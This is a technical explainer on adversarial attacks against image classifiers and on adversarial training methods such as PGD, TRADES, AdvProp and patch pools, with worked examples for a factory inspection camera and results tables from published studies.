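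The inventors prefer to sum the loss over several inputs in steps 4 and 5, which makes the result a universal perturbation. In one claim, the search also sets more elements of the drawn perturbation to zero as the rounds progress, so late candidates change only a few readings.

None of the nine claims limits the size of the perturbation. If each draw centres on the best perturbation so far, the perturbation can grow over successive rounds until the signal no longer represents the same object. When used for training, the method should include the projection step from PGD, which keeps the perturbation within a set limit.

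Random search requires one forward pass per candidate for each input and no backward pass, but it needs a great many candidates. In the ejector example with 150,528 inputs, the largest shift among 10,000 random sign patterns would be about 0.47, one hundredth of what FGSM achieves with a single gradient. Random search is better suited to short lists of features. When the list is very short, a program can try every combination instead. For example, six integer readings that may each change by up to 2 allow 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations. If none changes the label, this proves that no allowed change can alter the label for this input. With 20 readings, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a search that tries only some of them becomes the only practical option.

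Searches without gradients can also work on images if the candidates have a suitable structure. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one square patch of pixels at a time, at a random position, and keeps the whole perturbation close to the limit of the budget. On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind. On standard benchmarks, it sometimes outperformed gradient-based attacks. This can happen when a network's gradients are misleading, because PGD then misses adversarial inputs and the measured robust accuracy is too high, while random search is unaffected. Final tests of a trained classifier therefore often include an attack of this kind.

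## Training the classifier on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training runs a search such as FGSM or PGD before every weight update, so each update trains the classifier on inputs that its current version gets wrong.

### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

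The inner maximization is the attacker's search for a high-loss input, and the outer minimization adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce that loss on average. PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss during training does not by itself prove that the classifier is robust. Training with proved bounds instead minimizes an upper bound on the maximum loss.

As a program, with K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η:

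```text
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random numbers between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε] and x + δ to the valid brightness range
        h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h
    measure accuracy on held-out images, unaltered and under PGD
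    save θ if the accuracy under PGD is the best so far
```

The weight gradient h is computed with δ held constant, although the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ maximizes it exactly. A small shift of δ within the perturbation set then doesn't raise the loss to first order, so the missing term is zero. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because every image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

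With K attack steps, each update takes K + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with one in standard training. Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation.

### One update in numbers

The four-input ejector classifier gave a defective part a score of 0.15, and FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowered it to −0.07, so the part passed. Now train on that altered part, with its correct label "defective" and a learning rate of 0.5. For the loss ln(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), each weight changes by

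$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}\;x_i^{adv} = 0.5 \times 0.517 \times x_i^{adv}$$

and the offset changes as if its input were always 1.

| | Before | Altered reading | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 2 | 0.569 | +0.147 | 2.147 |
| Weight 2 | −3 | 0.431 | +0.112 | −2.888 |
| Weight 3 | 1 | 0.269 | +0.069 | 1.069 |
| Weight 4 | −1 | 0.531 | +0.137 | −0.863 |
| Offset | 0.35 | 1 | +0.259 | 0.609 |

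With the new weights, the unaltered part scores 0.63. The absolute weights now add up to 6.97, so the worst allowed change lowers the score by 6.97 × 8/255, or 0.22, to 0.41. The ejector fires in both cases.

An update on the unaltered part would have done nearly as well, giving 0.58 and a worst case of 0.36, so most of the gain comes from training on this part once more. The alteration adds a pull on every weight towards zero, here by 0.008, because FGSM lowered the readings with positive weights and raised those with negative ones. Over many updates, this pull limits the sum that an attacker can exploit.

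The offset accounts for more than half of the rise from 0.15 to 0.63, and it raises the score of every part, including sound ones. A classifier trained only on defective parts would soon eject every part. The batches therefore also need sound parts altered to look defective, because training on them lowers the offset again.

### Why stored inputs lose their force

Generating the adversarial inputs once and storing them would take much less computation, but they can stop being adversarial as the weights change. In the example, no weight changed sign, so the old altered part is still the worst one allowed. If weight 4 later rose above zero, the stored part's raised fourth reading would raise the score and help the classifier. Such reversals are much more common in a deep network, because the slope at each pixel depends on all the weights and on the rest of the image.

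The classifier can also memorize stored inputs, because they are a fixed set. This may be why the Microsoft network, after only two rounds of computing inputs and training on them, still did badly on images found by another method.

Frequently updating the perturbations doesn't help much if there are too few of them. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) tested an earlier method that trains against a single patch and adjusts it a little with every batch. The network learned to resist only one kind of patch. It labelled 41% of images correctly when the test attack started from random colours, but only 9% when the attack started from a piece of a real photograph.

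Old perturbations are worth keeping for tests. When Metzen and colleagues started their attack from random colours, the network's accuracy was 41%. When they started it from patches found in earlier epochs, the same network's accuracy was 12%. The network still had its old weaknesses, but the search from random colours no longer found them.

### Which loss to minimise

The simplest variation mixes clean and adversarial inputs. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (2020) describes a weight α that divides the loss between them:

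$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The loop above uses α = 0, so the classifier trains only on altered images. A larger α preserves more accuracy on ordinary images, which suits a machine that is rarely or never attacked.

TRADES, a method from 2019, also has two terms, but the second doesn't use the label. As Lechner and colleagues explain, it compares the output for the altered image with the network's own output for the original:

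$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL is zero when the two lists are equal. If a perturbation changes the probabilities for pedestrian, tree and empty road from 67%, 24% and 9% to 30%, 60% and 10%, the KL term is about 0.3. With β = 6, a common setting, it adds 1.8 to a clean loss of 0.41. The search must start at a random point because the two lists are equal at the original image, so the slope there is zero.

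The second term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled pictures, which a production line generates by the thousand. But it treats the network's own prediction as correct. If the network classifies a part with a faint crack as sound, the term trains it to repeat that mistake under every allowed change.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 by three methods under the same conditions. One of them, MART, gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, including Square Attack.

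| Training method | Small network, PGD with 100 steps | Small network, AutoAttack | Large network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.3% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 47.6% | 51.9% |
| MART | 52.8% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

MART leads under PGD but not under the stronger attack. TRADES keeps a lead of about one point, but its clean accuracy is two to three points lower. The larger network adds about four points, so the choice of loss function matters less than the amount of computation available.

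Adversarial weight perturbation alters the weights as well as the image. After finding δ, the program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the weight gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta+v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set 𝒱 limits the shift v in proportion to the size of each layer's weights. Training then moves the weights toward regions where small changes to them hardly affect the loss, and Lechner and colleagues report that such networks do better on new adversarial inputs. The method adds a forward and backward pass to each update.

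Weight averaging serves a similar purpose. The program keeps a running average of the weights, for example by adding 0.05% of the current weights to 99.95% of the old average after each update, and uses the average as the final classifier. Among the published figures that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, weight perturbation reaches 50.1% accuracy and averaging 49.9%. These figures come from different papers, so the gap is weak evidence that perturbation works better. Averaging is the one to try first because it needs less computation than perturbation and adds almost none to training.

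### Several kinds of perturbation at once

A camera above a belt may have to cope with noise, a shifted part and a smear on the lens. For perturbation sets 𝒮<sub>1</sub> to 𝒮<sub>m</sub>, training can use the worst result or the average:

$$\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

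When training covers m kinds of perturbation, minimizing the maximum loss across them suits an attacker who can choose which kind to use. Minimizing the average loss suits disturbances that all occur in normal operation, and the average can be weighted by how often each one occurs. Both methods require m attacks per image. Drawing one kind at random for each image approximates the average with a single attack.

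Training on one kind of perturbation gives limited protection against others. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50, a common network, helped with structural changes but not with colour changes. Protection can also fail against larger perturbations of the same kind. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained on perturbations up to size 0.3, resisted them up to that size but failed sharply just beyond it. The perturbation set should therefore include some margin beyond what the machine will encounter, as long as the labels remain correct.

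### Pretrained networks, synthetic images and size

A factory may have only a few hundred photographs of real defects, but adversarial training tends to need more data than standard training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical results in which the difference is large even for simple data.

Fine-tuning reduces the shortage of training images. The engineer takes a network already trained on a large general collection and runs the adversarial loop on the factory's own images, usually with a low learning rate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adapts networks trained on unlabelled images to ImageNet in this way, with and without additional synthetic images.

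The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the researchers added up to 50 million synthetic ones, and adding more continued to help. They also used the diffusion model's internal description of an image as an extra training signal, which raised robust accuracy further without lowering clean accuracy.

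This recipe is harder to apply to defects. A generator trained on forty images of cracks may draw a scratch and label it a crack, and the classifier will learn the error. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) also excludes all extra data from its comparison because, when synthetic images run into the hundreds of millions, some may closely resemble the test images and make the measured robustness too high.

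Network size matters more in adversarial training than in standard training, because the classifier has to label slightly altered versions of each image correctly as well as the image itself. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned successfully with standard training sometimes gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, which would make an ejector fire at every part or at none.

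Lechner and colleagues cite a theorem that a network can fit n training images with about n weights, but needs about n × d weights to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of input values per image. Their driving networks receive colour pictures of 160 by 48 pixels, so d is 23,040, and 10,000 training images would need about 230 million weights, while their enlarged network has 7.7 million. Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the true number is probably much lower, but the theorem helps explain why small networks do poorly.

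Zimmerli's comparison of 36 vision models supports the same conclusion. Making a model ten times larger reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, while using ten times as much data reduced it by only 3.2%. The attacks were random noise, masks and changes of style, made without access to the gradient, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

A large network may be too slow for the machine. If the belt moves at one metre per second and the ejector is 20 centimetres past the camera, the classifier has less than 200 milliseconds to classify each object. One solution is adversarial distillation, which *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as transferring robustness from a large network to a smaller one. The small network learns to reproduce the large one's outputs, and the machine runs only the small one.

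### Cheaper searches

The attack steps use most of the compute. Single-step training replaces PGD with FGSM, so each update takes two forward and backward passes. A random start makes the inputs more varied, and the N-FGSM variant uses more noise and doesn't clip the result.

Free adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, which takes little extra computation. The program goes through each batch several times and updates both the weights and the perturbation each time. The perturbation is always one update out of date, but Lechner and colleagues note that it still improves robustness.

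Other methods start the search from perturbations found earlier in training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one of these methods, FGSM-PGI, needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory on 64-pixel images, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM. Memory could limit the use of such methods on large camera images.

Pan and Yao ran more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. Some of their results for CIFAR-10, with the spread over three runs:

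| Training method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 min | 37.3 ± 0.3% |
| FGSM with random start | 32 min | 43.1 ± 5.3% |
| N-FGSM | 32 min | 47.8 ± 0.4% |
| Free adversarial training | 33 min | 44.3 ± 0.2% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 min | 49.9 ± 0.1% |
| PGD | 116 min | 44.3 ± 0.1% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 117 min | 50.5 ± 0.2% |

The fast methods that seem to beat PGD easily all use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row, PGD with weight averaging. The best of them come within about half a point of it using less than half the compute, though the test images are at most 64 pixels wide.

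### A learned starting point

Two Bosch methods, which share the idea of learning from earlier searches, aim at the same saving. In *Method and system for an adversarial training using meta-learned initialization*, a second network g with weights φ looks at each image and proposes a perturbation from which PGD starts. The patent's objective compares the classifier's output at the proposed start with its output where PGD ends up:

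$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\,p_{\theta_j}(x+g_\phi(x)) - p_{\theta_j}(x^{adv})\,\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The average runs over images and over states θ<sub>j</sub> of the classifier, because the start should remain useful while the classifier changes. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Set δ to g<sub>φ</sub>(x).
2. Take a few attack steps, each adding α · tanh(k · gradient) to δ and clipping it to the budget.
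3. Compute how the final loss depends on φ, and move a trial copy of φ so that the loss rises.
4. After a set number of batches, move φ part of the way towards the trial copy.
5. Update the classifier on x + δ so that the loss falls.

The smooth function tanh replaces the sign function because the sign function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so step 3 couldn't use it to compute how the attack steps respond to the starting point. Step 3 passes gradients back through the attack steps, which requires second derivatives of the classifier's loss, so the method saves time only if a good start replaces many steps. The algorithm also raises the loss directly, while the stated objective is to match two outputs, and doing one doesn't always achieve the other.

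There is some independent evidence that good starting points exist. *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports a learned pattern, the same for all images, that misleads networks with high probability after a single gradient step. This result is about attacks and doesn't show that a classifier trained this way stays robust.

### A pool of patches

Universal patches take even more computation, since finding a patch that works in most scenes requires a long search over many images. Metzen and colleagues ran 2,500 steps for each attack in their tests, which is far too many to repeat before every update to the classifier. During training, they instead keep a pool of patches and improve it a little at a time.

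For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the pool holds 1,000 patches. Each starts as a shrunken training image and has a fixed target class and step size. For every training image, the program:

1. draws five patches at random, each with a random position, and keeps the one with the highest loss;
2. improves it with five small gradient steps towards its target class;
3. updates the classifier on the image with the improved patch and the correct label;
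4. writes a mixture of 75% old patch and 25% improved patch back into the pool.

If a pixel of the stored patch has the value 0.40 and the five steps raise it to 0.60, the value saved to the pool is 0.45. The stored patch therefore keeps most of the changes made on earlier images, and the attack on the next image that uses it starts from a patch that is already effective. The different targets keep the patches from all exploiting the same weakness in the classifier.

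The test patches covered 14% of each image. Under the strongest of four attacks, the accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training with patches | 6% |
| One patch, adjusted with every batch | 9% |
| Pool | 53% |
| Pool, but starting from random colours | 23% |
| Pool, but with one gradient step instead of five | 45% |

Training took about two days on one graphics processor, only an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training with the same number of steps. Standard training took 11 hours. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

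The researchers also trained a traffic light detector. After standard training, a patch covering less than half a percent of the image cut the detector's average precision, a score that penalises both missed lights and false detections, from 0.41 to 0.09. After training with a pool of ten patches, precision fell only to 0.35, or to 0.38 when the pool started from pieces of real images. Many of the errors were detections of lights that weren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason. The researchers did not connect the detector to a car, but of the methods here, this one has the best evidence of working against perturbations that an attacker could print.

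The pool also appears in Bosch's patent filings. The rejected US application reproduced by Prosecution Insights claims the cycle of drawing, adapting, training and replacing. One of its claims covers filling the pool with scaled training images, ranked by how well they fool the classifier. In *Device and Method for Training a Classifier and Assessing the Robustness*, Finnie, Hutmacher and Metzen describe adapting the perturbations to randomly drawn images before the classifier trains on them.

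### Sudden collapse

Single-step training can fail within minutes while its own figures look better than ever. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these saved states, the following changed:

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
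|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD with 10 steps | 44% | 11% |
| Agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions (1 = same, 0 = unrelated) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In another run, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. FGSM always takes one step of the full perturbation budget, in the direction of the loss's slope at its starting point. The network can learn to reshape the loss so that this step produces a harmless input, while other points in the perturbation set stay as dangerous as before. The program is then practically training on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the effect to a backdoor, where a network reacts to one particular trigger pattern.

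Weak tests don't detect the collapse. After it occurred, Pan measured 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2 levels each, which can move a pixel by only 6 of the 8 levels allowed. The check during training should use at least ten steps and be able to move a pixel by the full 8 levels.

Saving the best weights can also hide a collapse during training. Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% in Pan and Yao's table, although Pan saw it collapse around epoch 20 of 100. The benchmark keeps the weights with the best accuracy under PGD, so the score probably comes from a network saved before the collapse, after only about a fifth of its training.

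*SORA* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including random starts, stronger noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting from past perturbations. The spread of 5.3 points in the table above suggests that random starts alone are unreliable. Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which changes slowly and in this setup reflects about the last five epochs. In several runs, the average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. When accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average.

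The threshold has to separate normal dips from the start of a collapse. Healthy runs never dipped more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered the reset in time, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had already degraded, and the network finished at 7.9%.

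Across four runs on CIFAR-10, the method averaged 50.5% and took about an hour per run. This matched PGD and weight averaging, which took twice as long. Without the reset, two of the four runs had collapsed. Pan calculates that four successes are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM, because the average drifts along with the weights. One other collapsed run kept a high accuracy under PGD on the held-out images, so even the recommended check can miss a collapse.

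### Slow decline

PGD training avoids the sudden collapse, but the classifier often gets worse late in training. Its loss on adversarial training images keeps falling, but so does its accuracy on new adversarial images. This is called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting by how gradually it happens, and attributes both to the classifier losing features that several classes share.

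The remedy is to stop training early or, as in the loop above, to save the weights with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Clean accuracy is the wrong measure to use because it can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. Weight averaging also helps. In Pan and Yao's table, it raises the result for PGD from 44.3% to 50.5%, a gain larger than the differences among most of the better methods.

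Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 images to decide when to stop training. At an accuracy of 50%, a measurement on that many images has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a drop of one or two points is no reason to stop. On a production line, the held-out images should come from different days or batches than the training images. If images of the same casting were in both sets, the classifier would look robust long after it had begun to memorise.

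### Labels made false by the budget

If the perturbation budget is too large, some training images end up with the wrong label, like the casting whose crack the perturbation had erased. The attack targets these cases because an image of sound metal labelled "cracked" has a high loss.

If the perturbation budget is so large that many altered images no longer match their stored labels, the adversarial loss stays high from the start of training, and the classifier drifts towards giving every image the same label. A network that is too small behaves the same way. To tell the two causes apart, an inspector can label a few hundred of the altered training images without seeing the originals. If the inspector often disagrees with the stored labels, a bigger network won't help, and the budget has to be reduced.

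Lowering the perturbation budget for only some training images may be enough. Wang and colleagues identified the images whose classification flipped with a tenth of the normal budget. When they reduced the perturbations on these borderline images, robust accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy could rise. Reducing them on the other images removed much of the robustness. Their full method, which also trains the network to respond evenly to mixtures of altered images, reached 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.7% for PGD training.

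Faint cracks are probably among the borderline images, so perturbing them less would keep their labels correct and reduce robustness only slightly. This is an extrapolation from CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and needs to be tested on images of real defects.

### Training for likely disturbances

A machine without attackers has little use for protection against the single worst perturbation. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim for probabilistic robustness, the chance that the classifier is still right after a random perturbation:

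$$\text{PR} = P_{x'\sim p(\cdot\,|\,x)}\big(\hat y(x') = y\big)$$

Their search has no fixed budget. It starts from a random image and takes noisy steps that lower

$$c_1\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 - c_2\,L(\theta, x', y)$$

so the first term pulls the image back towards the original and the second pushes it towards an error. The noise makes the search sample many harmful images near x instead of heading for the worst one. In the weight update, each image then counts in proportion to e<sup>−βL</sup>, which gives less influence to extreme cases.

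On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the results at the largest noise level tested were:

| Training | Correct under random noise | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| Probabilistic | 80.6% | 32.5% |

Probabilistic training gained 3.6 points under noise and lost 13.3 under PGD. On CIFAR-100, it gained 12.9 points under noise and lost 5.0 under PGD. At the lowest noise level, both methods were correct about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the choice between them matters mainly when disturbances are strong.

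The weighting probably contributes less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. With their example value of β = 0.001, an image with a loss of 5 counts only half a percent less than one with a loss of zero. Yet in one comparison, adding the weighting to FGSM training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.6%. More likely, the run without the weighting suffered catastrophic overfitting and the run with it didn't. The tables give one figure per setting and don't report the spread between runs.

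For a closed inspection cabinet, giving up worst-case robustness for average robustness is sensible in principle. But the noise in these tests changes each pixel independently, whereas dust, glare and a misplaced part change whole regions together. An engineer would have to replace the noise with disturbances measured on the production line, in both the search and the test.

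## When accuracy rises and when it falls

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to about 50%. Clean accuracy, which determines how often a machine errs in ordinary use, usually falls but rises slightly under some conditions.

### The usual loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training typically compare a new robust network with earlier robust networks. Readers therefore can't see how well the same network would have done with standard training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplies this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. For 184 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for a standard network of the same or a similar architecture and subtracted it from the robust model's clean accuracy. The mean differences, in percentage points, were:

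| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

A loss of 7.6 points means 76 more errors in every 1,000 ordinary images. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

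In Bunzel's results, at least three robust models beat their standard counterparts. The largest leads were 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet, and another CIFAR-10 model led by 0.17 points. In both CIFAR-10 cases, the robust and standard models are only approximately matched. In the 0.17 case, the robust network has 70 layers, while the standard one has 40 and is half as wide. A standard network of the full size might well eliminate the lead.

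Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. The standard accuracies come from many sources with different training recipes, and for ImageNet Bunzel used an older set of weights although an improved recipe exists. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest CIFAR-10 group had extra training data. The older weights and the extra data probably make the loss look smaller than it is. Some captions in the paper contradict its tables. For example, one caption puts every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, while the table gives a mean of 87.5%.

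The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper about images designed to be useless for training, includes a control experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. After PGD training with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, clean accuracy was 88.3%, 86.4%, 80.6% and 60.2%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points with the first doubling of the budget, 5.8 with the second and 20.4 with the third. An engineer who doubles the budget as a precaution may therefore get a classifier that makes many more mistakes on ordinary images.

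### AdvProp and its separate statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes each feature h, subtracts the feature's mean μ over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$\hat h = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Adversarial images can shift both the mean and the standard deviation that a batch normalization layer computes. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The layer then gives an average clean image the value −0.71 instead of 0, and an average adversarial image +0.71.

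Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that this mismatch causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial images. All other weights are shared. For each batch, the program:

1. runs PGD on the clean images, using the auxiliary layers;
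2. computes the loss on the clean images with the main layers;
3. computes the loss on the altered images with the auxiliary layers;
4. updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The finished classifier uses only the main layers. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with standard training and with training on the same mixture of images but a single set of layers. With a budget of 4 brightness steps, clean accuracy on ImageNet was:

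| Network | Standard training | Mixture, one set of layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

With the separate layers, the ResNets gain accuracy instead of losing it. The large EfficientNet gains 0.7 points with them and 0.6 with the plain mixture, so they add only 0.1 points. The small EfficientNet loses a little accuracy even with AdvProp, but it reached 77.6% with a budget of 1. The smallest budget is therefore a sensible starting point for a small network on a factory computer.

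Gains were larger on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the large EfficientNet's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. The network also made fewer errors on images with artificial noise, blur and bad weather. Outdoor cameras are exposed to these conditions, so this improvement matters more for a machine than the 0.7 points gained on ordinary photographs. Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so their results don't show that one network can be both more accurate and robust to attack.

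Ordinary image augmentation achieves part of the same gain. Compared with a basic training recipe, AutoAugment, a learned selection of changes such as rotation and shearing, raised the large EfficientNet's accuracy by 0.5 points. AdvProp raised it by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. For the small EfficientNet, AutoAugment added 0.5 points and AdvProp only 0.3.

AdvProp also takes far more computation than standard training: with five attack steps, each batch needs seven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited AdvProp to the total computation of standard training, which allowed only 15 epochs, and accuracy fell to 66.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't report results for a standard network trained with the extra computation, so part of their gain could come from longer training.

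Separate statistics are still in use. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, offers switchable normalisation layers for engineers who want to train adversarially without losing clean accuracy.

### Adversarial inputs as a penalty on steep slopes

Training on adversarial inputs can also raise accuracy on ordinary images. With a small budget ε, FGSM raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's slopes with respect to each pixel. Training on the altered image is therefore nearly the same as training on the original with a penalty on steep slopes. A network with few training images can fit accidental details of each one, but this often requires steep slopes, which the penalty discourages. Random noise has a weaker effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the loss cancel to first order.

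*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) applied such a penalty without needing labels. Like the later TRADES, it searches for the perturbation r that maximises the KL term between the outputs for the original and altered images, here with the Euclidean length of r limited to ε. The slope of this term is zero at the original image, so the program first moves the image a tiny distance in a random direction and computes the gradient there. This gradient leans towards the direction in which the output is most sensitive, and the program scales it to length ε. One round of this was enough in the experiments, and training took at most about three times as much computation as standard training.

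Virtual adversarial perturbations have an advantage over random noise because they point in the direction where the KL term curves most. Near the original image, this term is about ½ r<sup>T</sup>Hr, where r is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A virtual adversarial perturbation of length ε raises the term by ½ε²λ<sub>1</sub>, where λ<sub>1</sub> is the largest curvature in any direction. A random perturbation of the same length raises it, on average, by ½ε² times the mean curvature. If a CIFAR-10 network is sensitive in only one of its 3,072 input directions, random noise penalises that sensitivity, on average, 1/3,072 as strongly as the virtual adversarial perturbation does.

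Miyato and colleagues measured these error rates on unaltered test images:

| Training data | Neither method | Random perturbations | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels plus unlabelled images | not given | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels plus unlabelled images | not given | 18.56% | 14.87% |

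When training uses all CIFAR-10 labels, random perturbations provide 43% of the improvement. The adversarial direction matters most when labels are scarce, as they often are in a factory.

The best perturbations were sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the most useful ones left images "on the verge of total corruption", and still larger ones reduced accuracy. Developers therefore have to search for the right size using held-out images, because limiting perturbations to what people can barely notice would have excluded the most useful ones.

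More recent results also depend on the task. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that the average precision of a ConvNeXt network on unaltered recordings rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The researchers compared budgets on these same recordings, so the best figure may be slightly too high, but a variant that attacks the network's internal features reached about 0.54 at every budget tested. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found no visible loss of clean accuracy on MNIST, but all four networks exceeded 99.4%, which leaves hardly any room for a difference.

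### Competing explanations for the loss

Standard networks may rely on features that are useful but fragile. According to Xie and colleagues, Tsipras and others argue that this makes some loss of clean accuracy provably inevitable. A made-up inspection task shows how that could happen. The outline of a part, which no allowed perturbation changes, gives the right class 95% of the time. The classifier also has 10,000 texture readings, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. One reading is almost useless on its own, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

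An attacker who can shift every texture reading by 0.06 moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the texture classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. Adversarial training would make the classifier rely on the outline instead, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Accuracy on clean images falls by five points because the classifier no longer uses the texture, which was informative, and more training images wouldn't prevent this loss.

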